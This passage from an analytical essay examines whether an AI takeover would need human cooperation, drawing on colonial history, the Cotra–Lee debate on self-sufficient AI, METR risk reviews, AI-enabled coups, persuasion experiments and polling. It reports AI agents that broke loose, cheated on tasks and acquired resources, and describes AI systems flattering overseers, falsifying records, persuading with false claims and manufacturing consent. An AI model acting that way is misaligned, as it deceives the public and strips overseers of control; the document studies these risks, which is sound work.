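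Repression can also lead rival states to arm the opposition or impose sanctions, whether or not the ruler's own police are reliable.

| Cost to the ruler | Does it depend on using human agents? |
|---|---|
| Wages for police, soldiers and informers | Yes |
| Rewards to keep them loyal, and the risk that they refuse orders or seize power | Yes |
| Not knowing which subjects are hostile | Partly. Informers may lie or settle scores, but frightened people also hide their views from any other kind of observer |
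| Lower output and tax evasion | No. The loss comes from relying on unwilling people to do the work |
| Revenue lost by abandoning a district | Partly. A ruler with cheaper police could afford to hold more territory |
| Hostility from other states | No |

Rule without acceptance is most likely to end suddenly when the ruler's own agents, such as soldiers and police, disobey. A ruler can adjust to falling tax receipts over several years, but he may have only hours to respond if the army refuses an order to fire. Replacing the police with machines, including AI systems, would remove the risk that a policeman sides with the crowd, but a ruler who still lived off his subjects' work would still lose whatever they held back.

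## What an AI takeover would still need from people

Britain could rule India without most Indians' consent, but it needed their taxes, labour and soldiers. How much AI systems would need people to acquiesce likewise depends on what they would need people to supply. Rulers have relied on their subjects for at least six things: labour, revenue, soldiers, officials, information and technical upkeep. AI systems still depend on people for all six, though much more for some than for others.

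### What AI systems now get from people

A takeover would depend least on people for the work of officials, who mostly read, calculate, write and decide. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet the economic effect remained muted, so a model that can do a clerk's tasks in a test is evidently some way from replacing the clerk. AI companies have handed more work to AI than most employers have. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the campaigner Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, Claude's developer, including that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

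For now, an AI takeover would still need people for physical labour. Pay for human work has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and much of that work is physical. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how soon machines could take over physical work. Both accept that manufacturers already ship thousands of humanoid robots and that these robots are not yet very useful. Soldiers are also hard to replace, because an army that buys drones still needs people to arm, move and repair them.

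AI systems would also need money from people. Companies pay for the chips and electricity these systems run on with money from customers and investors, and Calvin's list puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at 500 billion dollars. But this need follows from the others, because money is useful mainly for getting other people to work. AI systems that could mine, build and repair everything themselves would need little money.

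Rulers rely on people for two kinds of information. Rulers have needed informers and census-takers to learn about their subjects, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance wider and more accurate, with fewer people involved. But rulers also need their subjects' practical knowledge. Much of the knowledge of how to run a chip factory, for example, exists only in the heads of the people who work there.

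Technical upkeep had no close parallel in the Raj. A broken telegraph line in India cut off a British district officer for a few days, whereas AI systems stop when the power station they run on fails. Their chips also wear out, and replacing them takes a supply chain that runs from quartz mines to the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number were forty million, that would be about one person in 200, a smaller share than the Raj needed to run India. The number is hard to estimate because chip technicians also need farmers, doctors and bus drivers, and nobody has worked out which of these supporting workers to count.

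In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and not because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

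METR had much fuller access for a second review that November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rates catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too.

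### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described the point at which AI systems would no longer need people at all. They would then be part of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a population of AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots that can keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

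To keep running, AI systems would need robots to constantly maintain the power grid, the buildings and the chips, and eventually replace them. To multiply, the systems could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power supplies. Over a longer period, they would also need to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

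The definition depends on what AI systems are doing as well as on what they could do. Suppose AI could run every power plant but people still ran them. If everyone died, the grid might fail before the AI systems could build enough robots to run the plants. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work.

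She chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it before reaching this milestone, while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They would then be in something like the position of the British in India.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In the debate, Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

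### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee bases his estimate largely on years of reporting on robots. Around 2020 he visited a university campus where Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels, carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving cars took a similar course. Ten years ago their software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to fix the rest.

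Lee thinks humanoid robots face harder problems. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a robot with all the relevant human abilities, he expects that producing the 100 million or billion reliable robots he thinks are necessary will take ten to twenty years.

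Cotra suspects that the robots' main weakness is their software. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful, and the question becomes how many there are. She also expects a reasonably sized AI civilisation to need only millions of robots.

If manufacturers made 10,000 usable robots this year and doubled their output every year, and none of the robots broke, they would have made about 5 million after nine years. That might be enough for Cotra, but the total would not pass 100 million until the fourteenth year. If output tripled every year instead, the total would be just short of 100 million after nine years. So if Lee is right about how many robots are necessary, Cotra's ten-year forecast needs production to grow extremely fast. Lee would also object to the assumption that no robots break.

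Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be to replace workers' unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and this knowledge is not all written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that AI may also learn well enough to work them out by reading and by trial and error.

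Lee argues that the profit motive for automation is weaker than it first appears, because a chip factory might not run much faster without its workers. Cotra answers that TSMC is the bottleneck for AI chips and is not expanding fast enough to meet demand, so anything that makes it easier to build and staff new factories will be worth a lot of money. This reply is convincing for chips, but less so for the thousands of other products that chip factories depend on, whose makers may have little reason to automate.

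Lee's best argument concerns these supply chains. People all over the world have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and unload trucks. Even if a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there for the last 1 per cent. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. She notes that AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from the same broad training. Robots may learn physical work the same way, but a mistake in a mine does much more damage than a mistake in an essay, so companies may be slower to let robots learn by failing.

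Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, through small self-replicating machines that resemble living things more than factories. Lee's only doubt is about timing, because he thinks the technology could take decades to develop. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could make scientific discoveries.

Cotra and Lee each said what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would watch how quickly robotic hands improve and how many humanoid robots manufacturers produce. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. Lee would watch the robots' numbers, abilities, cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in cheap humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would make him think he was wrong.

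Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised machines differently. If machines fixed to factory floors took over most of the work in chip plants, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects such machines to spread anyway, with people beside them to carry parts and make repairs. If specialised machines advanced quickly while few humanoid robots appeared, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people at each step. Repeating that count every year would do more to settle the argument than demonstrations by robot makers.

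### From self-sufficiency to supremacy

An AI population could be self-sufficient and still be much better off with human help. Later in 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra named three milestones for how much an industry still depends on people. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce something, however little, without any people. Farming has never reached it, because tractors and combine harvesters produce nothing if everyone stops work. An industry reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse.

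The invented figures below show the difference for an industry that makes 100 chips a day when people and AI work together.

| Milestone reached | Chips a day without people | Chips a day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 70 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

At adequacy, AI systems could survive a permanent strike by every person on Earth, but they would lose 97 per cent of their output, so they would have a strong reason to make concessions to avoid one. They would still lose 60 per cent at parity, and would lose nothing only at supremacy. People would therefore keep some bargaining power after AI became self-sufficient, as long as the AI systems wanted more than survival.

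Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything that goes into making and running AI, including chips, factories and power plants. She thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy and would not be completely shocked if it had passed that point. She expects research to reach parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as AI systems learned physical skills and companies built enough robots.

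She expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy in production, every country will rely entirely on automated armed forces, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. She also believes that AI could take control earlier, while it still needed people, so that need would not guarantee that people could prevent a takeover.

### Why governments look after their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any AI system trying to seize it. Citizens influence governments explicitly, by voting, and implicitly, because governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

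Governments have relied on citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff the administration. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this reliance pushed European states towards more responsive institutions. Even a totalitarian government needs people to run its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. The paper's main evidence of what happens when a state needs its citizens less comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so citizens have less influence over them, and they can use the money to keep the army and other important groups loyal.

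AI could make every state more like this. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would tax AI profits and lose much of their reason to care whether citizens were educated and productive. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might become too complicated for people to challenge. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by taking power away from voters than it would now. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to move in this direction anyway, because a country that kept people in these jobs could fall behind its rivals.

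This process would remove one of the main reasons rulers have had for seeking acceptance from the people they govern. It would not be an AI takeover as Bales defines it, however, because the AI systems would not have to seize anything.

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about small groups of people using AI to seize power. They argue that refusal by soldiers and officials, which Sharp also emphasised, has been an important protection against tyranny, and that a leader whose staff consisted of obedient AI systems would not face it. AI systems trained to follow every order would fire in situations where the troops in Leipzig and Bangladesh did not.

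One objection to both arguments is that rulers who needed people have often coerced them instead of serving them, as happened on Assam's tea plantations. Slave owners depended almost entirely on the people they enslaved. Mass schooling, which Kulveit and colleagues mention, is also ambiguous evidence. They cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, but she argued in 2022 that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience. So a government that no longer needed its people would lose a reason to mistreat them as well as a reason to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that such a government would still want the land, energy and materials that people use.

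Rentier states are weaker evidence than the paper implies. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it already had strong institutions. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that it does not. Norway's example suggests that laws and habits can protect citizens for decades after a government's need for their taxes declines. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and nurses, so its example shows only what can happen when a government depends less on their taxes.

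People may also be able to refuse earlier than the argument about coups assumes. Before an automated army exists, people have to design, fund and deploy it, and legislators, officers and engineers can object at each stage. This takes years, during which the leader still depends on people. However, each of them sees only a small step and may have a good military reason to take it, whereas a soldier told to fire on a crowd knows what the order means.

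### Who can still refuse

How much a refusal matters depends on how many people AI systems need and how easily the systems can replace them. This dependence is likely to shrink gradually, through roughly three stages: AI first needs broad collaboration, then only a few people, then no one.

| Stage | What AI needs | Who could stop it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Broad collaboration | Tens of millions of workers, and enough calm for them to keep working | Workers in any essential trade, if enough of them refuse together |
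| A few people | Thousands of workers or fewer, for tasks that machines can't do | Those workers only |
| Nobody | Nothing that people supply | Nobody, though a strike would reduce output until AI reached supremacy in production |

An AI takeover would now need broad collaboration from people, and Cotra guesses that this stage is nowhere near its end. Refusing to collaborate would still be hard. Gandhi could not organise enough refusal, and AI would be harder to boycott than foreign cloth if hospitals and banks ran on it. An engineer at a power station would find it hard to withdraw her labour from AI systems without cutting off her neighbours' electricity.

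Scarce skills may matter more than total numbers. Suppose AI systems needed 30 million workers, and only one person in a hundred was willing to work for them. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be 80 million volunteers, so if anyone could do the jobs, the AI systems could fill them all even if 99 per cent of humanity refused. But suppose 50,000 of the jobs required chip-making skills that only 100,000 people had. If one in a hundred of those experts was willing, the AI systems could fill only 1,000 of those jobs, and chip production would soon stop.

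AI may erode this advantage before robots can replace manual workers. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can, although he hoped people would not put up with it. The AI systems would still need a large number of people, but they could replace almost any individual. A strike by chip experts would therefore achieve nothing, and resistance would work only if most of the population refused to cooperate.

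Once AI systems need only a few people, everyone else's attitudes stop mattering to production. Cotra considers the exact number very important, because when it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Each of those workers would have far more power to disrupt than a clerk in the Raj had. But a few thousand people are also much easier to pay, watch or threaten than tens of millions, and a ruler who had to keep only them content could treat them extremely well. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low while AI still needed anyone, because the last human tasks are widely scattered. He could not say whether the number would be millions or hundreds of millions. If he is right, AI would go almost directly from needing many people to needing none.

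Once AI needed nobody, people could no longer threaten its survival by stopping work. AI systems might still want people to acquiesce, in the sense of not interfering, but they could get that by force or by being too strong to obstruct. Guha's scheme is awkward to apply here because it assumes rulers who want obedience and must coerce or persuade people to get it. AI systems that wanted nothing from people might do very little of either.

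People may not know which stage they have reached. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered tasks throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. They might then threaten a strike that would no longer work, or fail to use power they still had. Kuran's model suggests that workers who underestimated their importance would be less likely to start refusing.

### Whether the machines would obey

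Even a ruler who needed no people would need his machines to obey him. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, "if successfully controlled". That condition is hard to meet. A dictator with AI police would have to worry that their training had not given them the aims he intended, and they would have the means to remove him, like the soldiers in Svolik's theory.

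Disobedience among AI systems might look very different from a mutiny. Soldiers differ in courage and belief, so some refuse before others and the government gets some warning. Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably respond to the same order in nearly the same way. There may be no reluctant minority to slow things down if the model is disposed to obey, and the government could lose its whole force at once if the model is disposed to refuse a certain kind of order.

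AI systems that ruled for themselves would have the same difficulty if there were several of them. One might run power stations while another designed chips, and neither could continue without the other. If they had different aims, they would have to bargain, much as the British bargained with princes and landlords. Even copies of a single model might conflict if they had different instructions. Nobody knows whether very capable systems would find agreement easier than people do. They might be able to inspect one another's workings, or they might be much better than people at deceiving one another.

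A little evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents can organise themselves. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of the same name, describes groups of agents that broke loose at OpenAI that summer. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and they debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. Yudkowsky and his co-authors have long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they had reason to choose dramatic examples. None of the groups lasted long, and holding together for a few weeks is much easier than running an industry for decades. Still, the agents' behaviour makes it harder to assume that separate AI systems could never cooperate without human direction.

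Some researchers want AI systems to be able to refuse orders. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson proposed that governments and companies hand work to AI systems that follow the law and the organisation's rules rather than whatever a president or chief executive commands. The systems would report suspicious activity to several powerful people, and would be in place before events began to move quickly. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and clerks provide. But the AI would have to disobey its immediate superior in the right cases and no others. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic could detect a dangerous model suggest that developers cannot yet verify that an AI would do this.

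## Whether people would accept AI rule

AI systems might never have to rule against people's will, because people might hand them power one useful task at a time.

### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that by default people will give AI control of essential systems "willingly and enthusiastically", and will probably miss any chance to take it back. MIRI campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every intellectual task. The essay gives one writer's opinion rather than the position of the whole institute.

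The argument starts from companies' financial incentive to use AI. In 2016 Google used it to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Companies connect the best system they can get to whatever it improves, so any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be running much of the economy already. Supervision also takes time. In the essay's example of two investment firms with equally good trading AIs, the firm that follows every recommendation blindly makes more money than the one that studies each first, because it can trade far more often.

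Taking power back from AI would be painful. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths a week. A wider shutdown would need agreement among governments and publics that distrust one another. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

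The trading example assumes that the AI is reliable, which a firm can't know in advance. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes and nearly destroyed it. Regulators can also make every firm check its systems, so that nobody gains by skipping the checks. And in 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow Covid-19. But people could see that danger for themselves, whereas according to the essay, experts will still be arguing about AI when the time comes to act.

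In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) describes a possible future in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people are too slow. Christiano says he already doesn't understand how an Amazon warehouse works, but trusts that somebody does. In this future, no human would understand it. He doesn't think this is bad in itself, and even in his optimistic futures AI systems could take over if they all wanted to, so people would have to trust them not to.

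He also explains why that trust might be misplaced. When people can't follow how an AI makes decisions, they have to train it by rewarding results they like. A system trained this way may learn to produce good results, or it may learn to flatter people and falsify the records they check. People could then keep approving of AI systems because of evidence the systems supplied.

Neither account requires anyone to consent to AI rule. A hospital manager who buys a diagnostic system agrees only to use it for diagnosis, but thousands of decisions like hers could leave AI systems running a country without anyone deciding that they should. Gandhi said much the same of the Indians who bought the East India Company's goods. People would be collaborating, whether or not they also consented.

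Gramsci claimed that a group can lead before it governs, but leading in his sense requires more than this, because it means winning people over to a view of the world. An AI that drafts emails doesn't lead anyone, though one that people consult about what to believe might. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran surveys about AI in 2025. Its summary, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports that 67 per cent of respondents used AI for emotional support at least monthly. After talking to AI, 44.5 per cent felt more certain of their beliefs and 4.8 per cent less certain. But a chatbot that makes people surer of what they already think isn't leading them to a new view. Gramsci's leading groups also had programmes of their own, whereas any programme that chatbots now spread is more likely to be their developers'.

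### Experiments on persuasion

AI can change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this so far, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and covered 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue.

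On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were also less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more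 persuasive.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in opinion relative to people who had a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Shift (points) |
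|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters, so much of its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in a few minutes. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

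Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. But single conversations are a poor guide to what would happen if people talked to AI every day. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of any shift survives a month. For someone who has one conversation a month, the shift would level off at about 17 points, measured just after each conversation. With one a week and the same rate of forgetting, it would level off at almost 50. Real people would probably move less each time, but the example shows why the number of conversations could matter more than the eloquence of each one.

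AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So AI might win people's cooperation without changing what they believe, and an observer who saw only the signatures might wrongly conclude that it had changed their minds.

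These experiments don't measure consent to be ruled. A woman who moves from 50 to 62 on whether the state should own the railways has changed her mind about railways, but she still thinks the decision belongs to her or to Parliament, not to the AI. The models argued for positions that researchers had chosen, so listeners had no reason to suspect them of seeking power. An AI that argued for its own authority would meet more suspicion, and its opponents could use AI to argue back. All the participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and his co-authors say it is unclear how many people would sit through such conversations otherwise.

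### Trusting AI more than politicians

In some surveys, people trust AI more than they trust those who govern them. In January 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT were released, researchers at Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. A quarter would have preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Few of them can have had much experience of AI, so their answers probably reflected their views of politicians.

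The Collective Intelligence Project found more recently that 58 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots, which 55 per cent trusted. About 34 per cent trusted AI companies. Asked whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives, 37 per cent agreed. The project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent for a similar question about local representatives, but this may be the trust figure repeated by mistake. It also reports that 28 per cent would let an AI override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, which is closer to accepting AI rule than anything in the persuasion experiments.

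However, people who think AI would decide better don't usually want it to decide. In its ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project again found that about 37 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Even if all of that 3.7 per cent also thought AI could decide better, about nine in ten of the people who thought so did not want to hand decisions over. About half of all respondents wanted AI to explain the issues while they decided for themselves. Almost two-thirds said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people.

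People may reject a form of rule in a survey but put up with it in practice, so this refusal may not show how they would act under AI rule. On the same question, only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them. By that measure hardly anyone wants representative government, yet most people who have it obey its laws.

Participants in these rounds are also unusual. They join online, and two-thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. The project says the survey is not a nationally representative poll. A survey of the general population in mostly rich countries found more pessimism. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) asked whether governments' use of AI would achieve six good results, such as lower costs and fair treatment, and 35 per cent of respondents were not confident of any of them. Only 37 per cent were confident that humans would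 keep the final say in critical areas.

Use of AI is a weak sign of trust in it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. According to BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*, two-thirds used AI regularly and 58 per cent considered it untrustworthy. At least about a quarter of respondents therefore regularly used AI despite considering it untrustworthy.

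American attitudes show the same gap. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of 5,154 adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46 per cent. Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56, and confidence that shifts so easily with party politics would be a weak basis for AI rule.

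Personal agents can send emails or buy things through a user's own accounts, so their use is a test of whether people will delegate when it is convenient. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that about eight in ten respondents wanted agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters, even if that made the agents slower. Almost nobody had let AI handle money. Among people who used AI for work every day, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made an error. Respondents may become less strict if constant requests for permission annoy them.

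### Refusal

Americans are much more hostile to superintelligence than to chatbots. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligence. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) describes another poll that autumn, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

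Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of voters support it. But support for a complete stop depends on how pollsters ask. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered several options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

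The British government has taken up the same cause. In the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems. He hopes to secure an international agreement called the Manchester Compact while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. One of its principles would be that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

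All this is good evidence that people do not consent to AI rule now, but weaker evidence that they would prevent it. People can oppose AI rule in a poll without giving up any system they find useful, and a government can insist on human control while its departments come to depend on AI. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if companies built it. People who expect to lose control may organise to stop it, or they may decide there is no point. If they gave up, they would be acquiescing to AI rule without consenting to it, as Copland's account suggests most Indians did under the British.

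### Consent that rulers produce

Attitudes could change, and AI systems might be the ones to change them. Would consent count if the AI had produced it by manipulation?

The British political theorist Steven Lukes gave the standard account of this kind of influence in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He distinguishes three dimensions of power. In the first, one side wins an open dispute, as when a factory owner persuades a town council to vote down limits on smoke. In the second, the owner keeps the subject off the council's agenda. In the third, he shapes what residents want or think possible, so they never think to complain. Lukes thought the third dimension was the most effective because it prevents conflict from arising.

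It is hard to tell residents whose wants someone has shaped from residents who simply prefer jobs to clean air. Lukes drew on the political scientist Matthew Crenson's comparison of two steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where one company dominated, waited until 1962. Lukes also suggested watching what people do when they get a chance to escape. Low-caste Hindus who converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, for example, had probably not accepted the caste order as fully as their earlier obedience implied.

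Critics reply that Lukes's account lets outsiders dismiss any agreement they dislike by saying that it goes against people's real interests. Lukes later admitted that his first account was too simple, since people have interests that can conflict, and power over them can sometimes serve those interests. The philosopher Bernard Williams offered a test that does not require saying what people's interests are. He argued that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. One could extend this test to deception by asking whether people would still agree if they knew how they had come to agree.

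For AI, a researcher could begin by telling participants in a persuasion experiment which of the model's claims were false and seeing whether their opinions moved back. Finding out would be much harder in the world Christiano describes. If everyone relied on the same few AI systems for news, advice and fact-checking, researchers would have no comparison group, as East Chicago was for Gary, and people would have to rely on AI to check whether an AI had misled them.

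How much manipulation matters depends on why someone asks about consent. Manipulated people may support a ruler as loyally as anyone else, so someone asking only whether the ruler is secure can count their consent. Guha defines hegemony by comparing persuasion with coercion and does not require the persuasion to be honest, so an AI that deceived everyone and coerced hardly anyone would qualify. But manipulated consent can't make rule legitimate. People who agree only because an AI has deceived them are like a patient who signs a form after a surgeon has lied about the operation. They remain subject to what Bales calls domination, even if none of them objects.

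### Can a lawful transfer be a takeover?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to call it a takeover when people hand over power to AI systems honestly, legally and knowingly. On one definition, an AI takeover is any outcome in which AI systems end up with most of the power and resources, even if they earn their wealth, break no laws and leave people comfortable. People who use this definition can then distinguish bad takeovers, in which the AI systems used violence or broke the law, or in which the future turns out to have little value.

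Others in the debate think this stretches the word too far. They expect AI systems to gain influence gradually, through work, ownership and perhaps legal rights, while people tolerate the change because they benefit from it. They compare this to one generation succeeding another, which nobody calls a coup even if the old dislike what the young do with the world.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that parents can't replace their children with more obedient ones, whereas people who saw AI systems taking a growing share of power could build rivals that took less. Those who expect a gradual loss of control reply that the rivals would also be imperfect and would take some power themselves. The argument then depends on whether the losses stop. If people lose 10 per cent of their influence once and then learn to build AI systems that take no more, they keep 90 per cent. But if they lose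 1 per cent of what remains each year, they will have half left after about 70 years and a tenth after about 230.

The effect of acceptance also depends on how a takeover is defined. If a takeover is an outcome, consent may excuse it, but it is still a takeover. If a takeover requires someone to seize power against people's will, then no takeover has happened when people freely consent beforehand, although consent given afterwards would complete a conquest.

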